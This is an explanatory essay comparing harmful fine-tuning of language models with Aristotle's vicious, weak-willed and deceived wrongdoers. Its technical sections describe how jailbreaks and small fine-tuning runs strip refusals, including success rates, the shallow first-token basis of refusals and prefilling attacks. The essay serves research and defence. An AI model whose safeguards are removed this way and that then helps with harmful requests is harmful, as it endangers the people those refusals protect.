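# Harmful fine-tuning compared with vicious wrongdoing

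## Fine-tuning, refusals and three ways of doing wrong

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes or reverses the effects of a language model's safety training. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, normally decline to help with a bombing or a fraud. After brief training on bad examples, many of them answer such requests, and some also behave badly in areas the training didn't cover. Philosophers have long sorted human wrongdoing by its source. A person may act against good values, act on good values while misled about the facts, or have bad values. On one view, a model after harmful fine-tuning most resembles the person with bad values, whom philosophers call vicious.

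### Weights and prompts

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units in connected layers. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and training a model means adjusting its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a series of stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in any particular way. Developers then refine it with much smaller rounds of training. Fine-tuning is the general name for this later training, whoever does it and for whatever purpose. The weights stay fixed between rounds, and they store everything the model has learned, from French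 grammar to the habit of declining certain requests.

A prompt is the text that a model processes to generate an answer. In most chatbots, it consists of the user's message preceded by a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company running the service. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model to act as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil. If the pupil's wishes conflict with the developer's instructions, the model should follow the developer's instructions.

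A model gives the system prompt extra weight because it was trained to, not because the prompt reaches it through a separate channel. When Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, documented system prompts for an early version, the software developer Simon Willison noted with some surprise in *Claude: How to use system prompts* (2023) that the system prompt was just the text before the user's first turn. Anthropic promised that the model would follow this text more closely than what came after.

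In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its core values that was not in its system prompt. As Willison recounts in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training, and later published a full version more than ten times the length of the model's system prompt. An operator can delete a system prompt in a second, but removing something the model absorbed in training requires changing its weights.

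### How safety training produces refusals

A base model will continue almost any text, including a manual for poisoning people. Safety training is meant to stop it from producing harmful text like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they rate highly. In adversarial training, developers write inputs designed to make the model fail and then train it to handle them. The simplest method trains the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, so that it learns to respond to such requests by refusing.

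No set of training pairs can include every harmful request, so refusals have to generalize to requests outside the set. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), each training step that makes the model more likely to refuse one request also changes its probability of refusing others, and the effect is larger the more similarly the model processes the two requests. The model processes harmful requests in similar ways, so refusals learned on some carry over to the rest. They also carry over to harmless requests that merely sound harmful, because similarity is only a rough guide to harm. During the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusing ordinary prompts rose to about 10%.

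Safety training seems to make models withhold answers without removing the knowledge behind them. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared 26 models, some base models and some at later stages of training, on questions about culture. Refusals of sensitive questions rose with safety training, but the answers the models gave became no less accurate. A score for those answers rose from about 0.48 in base models to about 0.66 in fully trained ones. This result may not transfer from cultural questions to questions about weapons.

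Models also do not all refuse by the same mechanism. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three open models to refuse, and found that the training method changed how refusal worked inside the model. One method, which used written reasoning to justify each safety decision, left a distinctive pattern in all three models. None of the methods met all three of the researchers' goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

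### Changing the input and changing the weights

Someone who wants a harmful answer from a safety-trained model can change its input or its weights. Nearly everything in the comparison with human wrongdoing depends on this difference.

Jailbreaking works on the model's input. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it. Their attacker has an ordinary chat window and cannot see the weights or edit the system prompt. Attacks based on their two hypotheses about why safety training fails succeeded on over 96% of the test prompts against the leading models of early 2023, including all 32 prompts they drew from the companies' own safety testing. According to Bengio and colleagues, many current models resist most of the familiar methods, though attackers keep finding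 new ones. Even a successful jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the model will normally refuse again if someone sends the plain request in a fresh conversation.

Fine-tuning works on the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the process as a formula, and the formula also makes the contrast with jailbreaking exact. Let *s* be the system prompt, *u* the user's message, *a* an answer, and θ the whole set of weights. The model assigns each possible answer a probability, p(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ). A jailbreak alters *u* and leaves θ alone. Fine-tuning starts from a set of examples, each with its own system prompt, message and target answer, and searches for the change in the weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

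Σ −log p(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ)

Each example contributes one term to the sum. The term is small when the model gives the target answer a high probability, so shrinking the sum makes the target answers more likely. This procedure is safety training when the targets are refusals, but it can also use helpful replies to harmful requests as targets, which makes the model more likely to help with such requests. The new weights, θ + Δθ, then process every prompt, including prompts that look nothing like the examples.

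Qi and colleagues used only ten training examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, responsive to nearly any harmful instruction, at a cost of under twenty cents. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers upload training data without seeing the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and fine-tune it without going through a company. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) ran representative attacks under uniform conditions and found that results vary a good deal from model to model.

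Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even without bad intent. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defence, reserves the term "harmful fine-tuning attack" for deliberate attempts to break a model's safety training. But Qi and colleagues found that ordinary, well-meant training data also weakened refusals, though less, and the 2026 survey found that purely benign examples can still do so. The training's effect on the model therefore matters more than the trainer's intent in a comparison with human character.

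### One act, three explanations

Suppose a pharmacist sells a customer a lethal dose of a drug, and someone dies from it. The sale could have at least three different explanations.

Perhaps the customer begged and bullied for an hour. The pharmacist knew what the dose would do, thought it wrong to hand it over, could still have said no, and gave in. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes it as free, intentional action against one's own better judgment, and sets out three conditions from the philosopher Donald Davidson. The agent acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. The worn-down pharmacist meets all of them. (Plato's Socrates denied that anyone ever could.)

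Or perhaps the prescription was a convincing forgery. The pharmacist believed that a doctor had ordered this dose for a patient who could tolerate it. The sale went against the pharmacist's values, but they didn't realize this because they had been misled about the facts. This is deceived wrongdoing, and many people would put most or all of the blame on the forger.

In the remaining story, nobody pressures the pharmacist or lies to them. They know that the dose will kill and do not care what happens. This is vicious wrongdoing in a sense that goes back to Aristotle, which means doing wrong because one's values favour it or give no weight against it. It does not require cruelty, so a pharmacist who takes no pleasure in the death and only wants to close up for the evening is still vicious in this sense.

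The three pharmacists hand over the bottle in much the same way, but they respond differently when the circumstances change. The worn-down pharmacist refuses the next customer who asks without an hour of bullying. The deceived pharmacist grabs the bottle back after learning of the forgery. The uncaring pharmacist was under no pressure and knew the facts all along, so neither change applies.

Pressure in the prompt, through insistence and instructions that leave little room for refusal, can lead a language model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The model may also answer because the request is disguised as something innocent. Or it may answer an undisguised request, without pressure, because someone has fine-tuned it.

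Pressure in the prompt roughly resembles the bullying customer, and a disguised request roughly resembles the forged prescription. Two hypotheses from Wei and colleagues give these comparisons some support. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, which is at least something like pressure. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that pre-training covers a far wider range of inputs than safety training does, so a request can arrive in a form that the model can process but has never learned to refuse.

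This second hypothesis fits deception only in part. Deception, as Bengio and colleagues define it, means systematically inducing false beliefs, but a request in an unfamiliar form need not contain anything false. The sorting of cases is also loose. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies a harmful request disguised as an educational question under competing objectives, though it seems a clear case of forgery. The paper also treats the whole two-part account only as a prominent hypothesis. The pairing with weakness of will is problematic too, because weakness of will requires acting against one's better judgment, and it is not obvious that a model under pressure has a better judgment to act against.

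The claim under examination is that the fine-tuned model is like the uncaring pharmacist. Whether this is true depends largely on whether fine-tuning changes anything that deserves to be called values, or only removes a habit of refusing.

### Looking inside a model

A model's answers, like the camera footage, don't settle that question, so researchers also study what happens between the prompt and the answer. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from those numbers. For example, researchers run many harmful and harmless inputs through the model and train the probe to tell them apart using only the activity. If the probe then sorts new inputs correctly, the activity contains the information needed to distinguish them, but the model may not use it.

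Steering tests whether a model uses a direction, which is a pattern in its activity that tracks a concept. Researchers first look for the direction, often by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless inputs from its average on harmful ones. They then strengthen or suppress that pattern while the model runs, without changing the weights. If refusals appear and disappear accordingly, the direction helps cause them.

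*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that the models' activity at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. A little later, after the fixed text that closes the user's turn, it clustered by whether the model would refuse. Harmfulness and refusal did not always go together, and steering along the direction for each had opposite effects on a task designed to separate them. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it, which matters for any comparison with a person who does something they know is wrong.

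These methods have limits. Andy Arditi and colleagues titled a well-known paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and the title of a 2026 paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, disputes that claim. Bengio and colleagues judge that current tools for monitoring internal activity are not yet robust or reliable.

### "Values" and "beliefs" in a model

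Words such as "value" and "belief" need a less demanding, functional sense when applied to models than when applied to people. A functional value is a stable disposition to favour some outcomes over others across many situations. A functional belief is an internal state that represents things as being a certain way and shapes the model's answers to match. Using these terms does not imply that a model has feelings or consciousness, or settle whether anyone could fairly blame it.

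Developers already speak in roughly this way. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* a detailed description of its "intentions for Claude's values and behavior", and concedes that the model's behaviour might not always live up to it. Such a document records the developer's aims, but the functional values a model actually has depend on its weights, which a customer can change by fine-tuning the model on a small file of examples.

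## What makes a wrongdoer vicious

Aristotle distinguished vice from weakness of will in the fourth century BC. In Book 7, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he compares two people who overindulge in the same bodily pleasures. One, whom translators call intemperate, thinks this is the right way to live. The other, who is weak-willed, thinks it isn't but overindulges anyway. Intemperance is only one vice, but Aristotle uses it to make general claims about vice.

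A vicious person and a weak-willed person may do exactly the same things. Aristotle says that weak-willed people do unjust things without being unjust, and compares them to the people of Miletus, who in an old joke are not stupid but behave as stupid people do. The chapter gives six marks that distinguish the vicious person from the weak-willed one.

### Vice and weakness of will, mark by mark

A vicious person chooses to do wrong, whereas a weak-willed person does wrong despite having chosen otherwise. *Curable and Incurable Vice in Aristotle* (Solis 2025) explains that a choice in Aristotle's sense contains a wish, which is a rational desire for something the person takes to be good. Suppose two people each drink six glasses of wine. The weak-willed one had resolved to stop at two, and so drank the last four voluntarily but did not choose them, whereas the intemperate one chose all six.

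The vicious person's judgment already approves the act, so they need no strong passion to do it. One chapter earlier in Book 7, Aristotle observes that people think worse of someone who hits another person calmly than of someone who does it in a rage. He asks what the calm person would have done if angry.

A weak-willed person acts against their own decision and regrets it once the craving passes, because they still hold that decision. An intemperate person acts as they chose to and stands by the choice, so they feel no regret. Aristotle infers that weakness of will is curable and intemperance is not, since nobody can cure a person who cannot repent.

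Vicious people also do not notice their vice, whereas weak-willed people usually know that they are weak. Midgley (1984), in *Wickedness*, points out that contentedly vicious people seldom describe themselves as vicious, and instead justify what they do or dismiss moral questions as pointless. Barney (2019), in *Becoming Bad*, argues that this takes some effort. On her reading of Aristotle, a bad person's reasoning has become corrupt and produces rationalizations and denials that hide the right aims from the person and sustain the bad habits.

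Aristotle explains the next mark, continuity, by comparing diseases. Vice is like dropsy (swelling caused by trapped fluid) or consumption (tuberculosis), which patients have all the time. Weakness of will is more like epilepsy, which comes in fits with stretches of health between them. An intemperate person has the wrong values even when nothing is tempting them, but a weak-willed person goes wrong only when tempted. The tendency to give in may still last a lifetime. Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Vice*, notes that Aristotle counts weakness of will as a settled character too, although it shows only in episodes.

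The weak-willed person is also easier to dissuade, because they pursue the pleasure without being convinced that they should. The intemperate person is convinced, because they are the kind of person who pursues such things.

The last mark of vice, which underlies the others, is the loss of the right starting point for action. Aristotle says that every action has a starting point, or principle, which is the end the person acts for. He compares it to the hypotheses of mathematics. A proof begins from hypotheses that it cannot also establish, and deliberation likewise begins from an end and works out how to reach it. Vice destroys the right starting point, which virtue preserves. It also survives in the weak-willed person, which is why Aristotle thinks that such a person is better than an intemperate one and not simply bad.

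From this he concludes that argument does not teach the starting points, either in mathematics or in action. Right opinion about what to aim at comes from virtue, whether natural or formed by habit. Take the uncaring pharmacist, who sold a lethal dose knowing what it would do. The pharmacist agrees that the dose will kill, but the conclusion "so don't sell it" also depends on the premise that a stranger's death counts against a sale. The pharmacist does not accept that premise, and being cleverer or better informed would not change this.

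Aristotle returns to the point in Book 10, where he says slightly more mildly that it is hard, if not impossible, to argue people out of traits that have long been part of their character. A person who lives by emotion will not listen to an argument against doing so, and would not understand it. Habit has to prepare the mind first, as a farmer prepares soil for seed. Aristotle thinks fear of punishment can restrain people whom argument does not move, but people can obey out of fear without changing what they value.

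In Book 7, chapter 10, Aristotle compares the weak-willed person to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked person to a city that uses its laws but has bad ones. Stricter enforcement would improve the first city and make the second worse. The weak-willed person judges rightly but doesn't make full use of that judgment, a condition Aristotle compares to being asleep or drunk. He calls such a person half-wicked because their choices are good even though their conduct is not.

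### The person who is misled

The deceived wrongdoer belongs to a different discussion, about which acts deserve pardon. In Book 3, chapter 1, Aristotle says that an act is involuntary if it happens by force or because of ignorance of the particular circumstances: what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument, with what result, or how gently or hard. His examples include a woman who takes her own son for an enemy and someone who gives a patient a drink to save them but kills them with it. The second example closely resembles the case of the pharmacist with the forged prescription.

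Ignorance of what is worth pursuing does not excuse wrongdoing. Aristotle says that every wicked person is ignorant of what they ought to do, and that this kind of error makes people unjust and bad in general. If it were an excuse, it would excuse every wicked person. So someone charged with theft can offer the defence that they thought the coat was theirs, but not that they didn't know stealing was wrong.

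Aristotle also holds that a person who acted because of ignorance acted involuntarily only if learning the truth brings pain and regret. If the person isn't sorry, he classes the act separately, as "not voluntary". Suppose the pharmacist who was deceived by the forged prescription hears that the customer's victim has died, and shrugs. The forgery still explains the sale, but the shrug suggests that the pharmacist might have sold the drug without it. A deceived person can also be vicious, and the way to find out is to correct the false belief and see what the person does next.

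Aristotle also separates acting *because of* ignorance from acting *in* ignorance. Drunk or enraged people may not know what they are doing, but the drink or the anger causes their actions, and the ignorance only accompanies it. Elsewhere in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that errors caused by ignorance are pardonable, while errors people commit in ignorance because of some inhuman passion are not. He thinks people who do harm on purpose show that they have an unjust character.

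### Do vicious people have regrets?

Two books after the comparison with dropsy, Aristotle seems to contradict himself. In Book 9, chapter 4, he argues that bad people are full of regret and cannot even be friends to themselves. He says their appetites conflict with their reasoned desires. They look for company because when they are alone they remember the terrible things they have done and expect to do more, and some of them kill themselves.

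Part of the difficulty comes from a comparison in Aristotle, which Solis and Müller both translate as saying that bad people are in conflict *like* the weak-willed. In another translation, the weak-willed are an *instance* of the inferior people he means, so a reader could attribute the conflict to them and take the vicious to be untroubled. The difficulty remains even on that reading, because the chapter goes on to people who have committed dreadful crimes, and they are wretched too.

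Suppose the uncaring pharmacist has been selling lethal doses for cash for ten years. On one evening, the police have just called and prison looks likely. On another evening, business is good and nobody suspects anything. Scholars disagree about what Aristotle's vicious person would feel on each evening.

On the principled reading, the pharmacist regrets nothing on either evening, and would see prison as a misfortune but not as a sign that the sales were a mistake. Roochnik (2007), in *Aristotle's Account of the Vicious*, reads Book 7 this way. Reason and desire agree in the vicious person, as they do in the virtuous one, so there is no inner struggle, but in the vicious person they agree on the wrong things. Roochnik imagines a man who hits someone because he feels a mild urge to and sees nothing wrong with assault. This reading closely fits Book 7, where the intemperate person thinks it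 right to pursue the pleasure, but it does not fit Book 9, and Roochnik accepts that Aristotle is inconsistent. He finds the inconsistency forgivable because decent people see the wicked in both ways. They find the calm wrongdoer chilling and hard to believe in, and they want such a person to suffer for the wrongdoing.

Müller rejects the principled reading even for Book 7. His vicious person has no settled view of what is good, and chooses whatever looks most pleasant at the time. A coward treats safety as the most important thing when he throws away his shield, but forgets about it when he has a chance to commit adultery. Müller's case rests partly on the position of "always" in Aristotle's sentence about the intemperate person. The sentence can mean that they think one should *always* pursue the pleasure at hand, which is a principle, or that they *always think*, each time a pleasure turns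 up, that they should pursue it, which is only a habit. Müller prefers the second reading because the word order favours it and because no one who had reflected on pleasure would adopt a rule as stupid as the first.

He also argues that vice goes unnoticed because a vicious person has never formed a view of the good, and so has no standard by which to notice anything wrong. Someone with a worked-out bad view of life, by contrast, would soon find out that other people reject it.

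On Müller's reading, the pharmacist has regrets on the evening of the police visit but not on the other evening. These regrets are real, but they are about the pharmacist's own troubles, not the dead. Müller compares the pharmacist to a smoker who falls ill, comes to despise their earlier self for smoking, and will probably stop caring about health after recovering. He does not deny that principled villains exist, but he thinks Aristotle would class a religious fanatic who has to suppress compassion to kill, for example, as a perverted case of self-control. On this reading, vice in Aristotle's sense is mainly a failure to guide one's life by reason.

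Solis objects that Müller's account leaves the vicious person too little to stand by. Aristotle compares the vicious to a city that keeps to its bad laws, but on Müller's account the city would keep changing them. The objection has force. Müller can say that the person is convinced while acting, but a conviction that lasts only as long as the pleasure is not much like a law that a city keeps to.

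Karen Nielsen, a philosopher whose work is discussed in *Vice in ancient philosophy* (*Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, 2025), finds some truth on both sides. Her vicious person lives by a principle but regrets the results, because the life is unsatisfying even by that person's own standards. The cause is a feature of human appetite that the Greeks called *pleonexia*, a desire to have more than other people, however much one already has. Nielsen's pharmacist may therefore be miserable even on the good evening, but about having too little money rather than about the victims.

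Solis argues instead that Aristotle is describing two kinds of vicious people. Those in Book 7 feel no regret and are incurable, while those in Book 9 regret what they have done and are curable. Solis illustrates this with two men, Igor and Connor, who both grew up indulging themselves and came to think that a good life is one with as much pleasure as possible. Igor never encountered better values. Connor once spent time in a place where people disapproved of excess, and he learned to value moderation there. Back home he stopped acting on that value, but he never quite lost it. It is too weak to change what he does, but it makes him feel that his behaviour is disgusting, though he can't say why. If the pharmacist is like Igor, neither evening brings regret. If the pharmacist is like Connor, even the good evening is distressing, because the memory of the sales is painful even when they have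 done the pharmacist no harm.

There is good evidence for the distinction between curable and incurable vice. In Book 9, chapter 3, Aristotle says that one should immediately drop a friend who has turned bad only if the friend is incurable. But in Book 7 he says that the intemperate person is *bound* to be without regret, which sounds like a claim about all intemperate people. Solis can reply with a passage from Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics*, where "intemperate" covers both people who are hard to cure and people whom no punishment can cure. Still, Solis grants that Aristotle never discusses the distinction in detail and seems not to have noticed any contradiction between Books 7 and 9. Connor's psychology is a plausible reconstruction.

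On all these readings, the pharmacist goes on selling the next morning. The buried value Connor describes never affects what the pharmacist does, and the regret Müller describes lasts only as long as the trouble that caused it. The readings differ on what the vicious person has in him besides the values that guide his actions.

### Can a vicious person know that the act is wrong?

The uncaring pharmacist may know perfectly well that selling the dose is wrong. But if vice is unaware of itself, vicious people would seem either to think their acts right or to have no opinion. Schuster, in *The Moral Psychology of Vice*, turns this into a dilemma. Aristotle contrasts vice with weakness of will and with bestiality, an amoral state. If vicious people recognize that they are doing wrong, they begin to look weak-willed. If they don't, they begin to look amoral, and it becomes unclear why anyone should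 hold them to account.

One solution is to distinguish several kinds of vice. In *Immorality*, Milo (1984) doubts that Aristotle's two types, wickedness and moral weakness, are enough, and argues for at least six. In *Wickedness Redux*, Barry distinguishes Milo's forms of wickedness by whether the wrongdoer believes the act is wrong.

Some wrongdoers act on bad principles, believing that the wrong they do is right. Milo calls this perverse wickedness. An example would be a pharmacist who sells poison to rid the town of its weaker members, thinking it is better off without them. Of Milo's types, this is the closest to the principled reading of Aristotle. Milo gives such people some credit because they are at least conscientious.

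Other wrongdoers are preferentially wicked. They believe that the act is wrong and have some desire not to do it, but have a stronger desire for what it will bring. An example is a pharmacist who would rather not kill anyone, but would much rather have the money. A weak-willed pharmacist could have the same conflicting desires, but would sell despite thinking that refusing was better, all things considered. The preferentially wicked pharmacist thinks that selling is the best thing to do overall, even though it is wrong.

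Still others lack moral concern, and Milo divides them into two types. The morally indifferent person believes that the act is wrong but feels no remorse or shame. The amoral person has no moral principles about acts of that kind, and so believes neither that the act is wrong nor that it is right. Barry doubts that amoral people are clearly to blame, since young children and animals are probably in the same position.

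Milo also describes moral negligence, in which a person knows that a kind of act is wrong but fails to see that their own act is of that kind. Barry points out that the mistake may be entirely innocent. In Aristotle's terms, it would often be ignorance of a particular, and the person would belong with the deceived.

Milo's types partly resolve Schuster's dilemma. Someone who does what they believe is wrong need not be weak-willed, because the belief may carry little or no weight in their decision. Barry finds a similar idea in the philosopher Stanley Benn, for whom a wicked person must have some humane principles available. The considerations that should make a choice painful have been neutralized, so the person finds it easy. In Benn's example, Hitler had access to the humane principles of the European moral tradition, but an Aztec priest who sacrificed innocent people in the belief that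 it was right did not.

Several philosophers, including Milo and Benn, have held that the worst people do evil for its own sake. Barry replies that this describes hardly any of the real people we call evil. He cites Hannah Arendt's view that Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, had no motive beyond his own career.

The same reasoning applies to the functional values of a language model. If a model represents a request as harmful and helps anyway, that alone does not show that it is acting against its values. A weak-willed agent, a preferentially wicked one and a morally indifferent one would all represent the request as harmful. They differ in how much this representation affects what they do, and in whether anything in them still favours refusing.

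### The marks compared

The table below covers all three kinds of wrongdoer. The entries for the vicious person follow the plain sense of Book 7. The entries for the deceived person follow from what Aristotle says in Book 3, though he gives no matching list there.

| Mark | Vicious | Weak-willed | Deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | Knows them | Knows them | Has an important one wrong |
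| Choice | Acts on it | Acts against it | Chooses something harmless and does harm by mistake |
| Regret | None | Once the temptation passes | On learning the facts |
| Awareness of the fault | None | Present | None until the facts come out |
| Pattern over time | Continuous | In episodes | Lasts as long as the false belief |
| Response to persuasion | Resists it | Easy to persuade | Changes course when given the facts |
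| Starting point of action | Lost | Intact | Intact |

The entries on facts, choice and pattern hold for the vicious person on all the readings, although Müller understands choice and pattern differently. On his reading, the choice expresses whatever attracts the person at the time, and the pattern is a continuing lack of any settled aim.

The entry on regret depends most on which reading is used. The principled reading leaves it unchanged. Müller and Nielsen would allow that wrongdoers can regret how things turned out for them, and Solis would allow that curable people can regret the acts themselves. Solis's distinction also qualifies the entry on persuasion, since curable people can reform, though Connor needed new habits and new company as well as instruction.

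On every reading, the vicious person has lost the starting point. On the principled reading a bad aim replaces it, whereas Müller thinks no stable aim does. An agent that did harm whenever a prompt invited it, with no consistent goal, could therefore count as vicious for Müller but would be a doubtful case for Roochnik.

Anyone who accepts that Milo's preferentially wicked and morally indifferent people are vicious must reject Aristotle's claim that vicious people are unaware of their vice. The test then becomes whether this awareness changes what the person does.

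## How fine-tuning removes refusals

Aristotle thought people become vicious through long habit, but a language model can lose most of its refusals in six training steps. The comparison with vice would look weak if those steps changed only a superficial habit of speech, so it matters what they change and why so few are enough.

### One training step

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, given the prompt and the answer so far. Each example's term in the sum that fine-tuning minimizes, known as its loss, is itself a sum over tokens. Let *x* be the prompt, *a*ₜ the token at position *t* of the example answer, and θ the weights, as before. The loss is

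L(θ) = −Σ log p(*a*ₜ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁; θ)

where the sum runs over every position in the answer. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave a probability of 0.02 adds about 3.9.

The training program then calculates, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight were slightly larger. The list of all these rates is called the gradient, ∇L(θ). One training step changes the weights by the rule

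θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

Here θₖ is the full set of weights after *k* steps, θₖ₊₁ is the set after the next step, and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that controls the step size. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. A step usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and most training programs use a refined version of the rule.

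Every prompt runs through the same weights, so the step also affects requests that are not in the training set. Take some other request *x*′ and a possible answer to it, *b*. After a small step on one example with the answer *a*, the change in log p(*b* | *x*′; θ) is approximately

η ∇log p(*a* | *x*; θ) · ∇log p(*b* | *x*′; θ)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. The total is positive if the changes that make *a* more likely also tend to make *b* more likely. Helpful answers about fraud and poison share few words, but both require the model to answer where it would normally refuse. Over several examples, the parts of the gradient that concern fraud or poison tend to differ, while the part that favours answering adds up. Safety training spreads refusals in the same way, and fine-tuning reverses the process.

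A model can sometimes fit its fine-tuning examples without changing much else. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes harmful fine-tuning as teaching a model to switch from refusing to complying, and examines when this switch spreads to new harmful requests. It spread only when the model started far from the target behaviour and the examples shared no superficial feature that let the model fit them while leaving its other refusals alone. In two runs that began about equally far from the targets, the model later failed to refuse 69% of harmful test requests when the examples had no such feature, and 5% when they had one. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by small variations in training.

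### From ten examples to a closed service

After training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples in 2023, Qi and colleagues tested it on 330 harmful requests that were not in the training set. The requests covered 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and another model, GPT-4, graded the answers. The share of answers with the worst possible grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five training steps, and to about 80% when the researchers used fifty examples. This fine-tuning undid safety training that had used thousands or millions of examples.

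Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals less, but still substantially. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with the other. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training as it learned new material, or that training it to be more helpful might conflict with training it to be harmless.

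Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the new material was responsible. They fine-tuned two small open models on similar harmless data, and harmful compliance rose substantially in every case. When they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, harmful compliance rose much less. This suggests that the new content was responsible, rather than the mere process of adjusting weights. They also found that two training runs with the same data and settings could leave the same model complying with 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending only on the random numbers used in training. The 2023 results are therefore better evidence that the effect is large than of its exact size.

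In September 2024, OpenAI shut down the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo used in those experiments, according to the company's *Deprecations*. But Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that fine-tuning could also remove the safeguards of newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Companies that sell fine-tuning have added checks before and after training. By March 2025, Microsoft was screening customers' training data for harmful content and then testing the resulting model before customers could deploy it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) proposes giving this job to an AI auditor, which can inspect the training data, question both the original and fine-tuned models, and assign a risk level.

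Some companies have also stopped offering fine-tuning, or are about to. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, no model in the API has supported fine-tuning since May 2025, although Google continued to offer it on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026. In July it also excluded customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new training jobs from anyone. OpenAI gave no safety reason in its published timeline. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. None of these measures affects open-weight models.

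### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that a few steps of fine-tuning can have a large effect because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When the researchers sent harmful requests to Llama-2's chat version, 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

An invented example makes the importance of the opening easier to see. Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request with either "Sure" or "I cannot". After "Sure" it gives harmful help 90% of the time, and after "I cannot" it does so 1% of the time. Safety training has reduced the probability of "Sure" to 2%. The overall probability of harmful help is then

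0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

Now suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of "Sure" to 95% and changes nothing else:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.86

The model now gives harmful help 86% of the time instead of 3%, although it behaves exactly as before after either opening.

Fine-tuning would also change the opening of an answer first. If an example answer begins with "Sure", that unlikely token adds 3.9 to the loss, while each later token that is already probable adds perhaps 0.1. Qi, Panda and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and measured each token position separately. The loss and gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's behaviour changed most there too. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

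The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. In ordinary writing, people who begin "I cannot" seldom go on to help, and a base model learns this pattern in pre-training. Safety training can therefore make a model mostly safe just by raising the probability of such openings.

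The usual training methods do little to teach a model more than to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't normally write half of a harmful reply and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, once the model's answers reliably open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes it for what it would have written after a different opening. When researchers supplied the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama-2 continued it harmfully 57% of the time.

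The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment that repeated the harmful fine-tuning with a penalty on large changes to the first five tokens of the model's answers. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose to 88.9% without the penalty, but only to 4.6% with it. The penalty barely reduced the model's ability to learn harmless tasks. A company that runs the training could use this penalty, but someone training an open-weight model could leave it out.

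But the opening words only partly explain how fine-tuning removes refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues also trained a version of Llama-2 to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, its rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, so its safety training now affected the answer well beyond the opening. Harmful fine-tuning could still undo this training, although less completely in several cases. Wang and colleagues also cite a later attack that gets past defences acting only on the first tokens.

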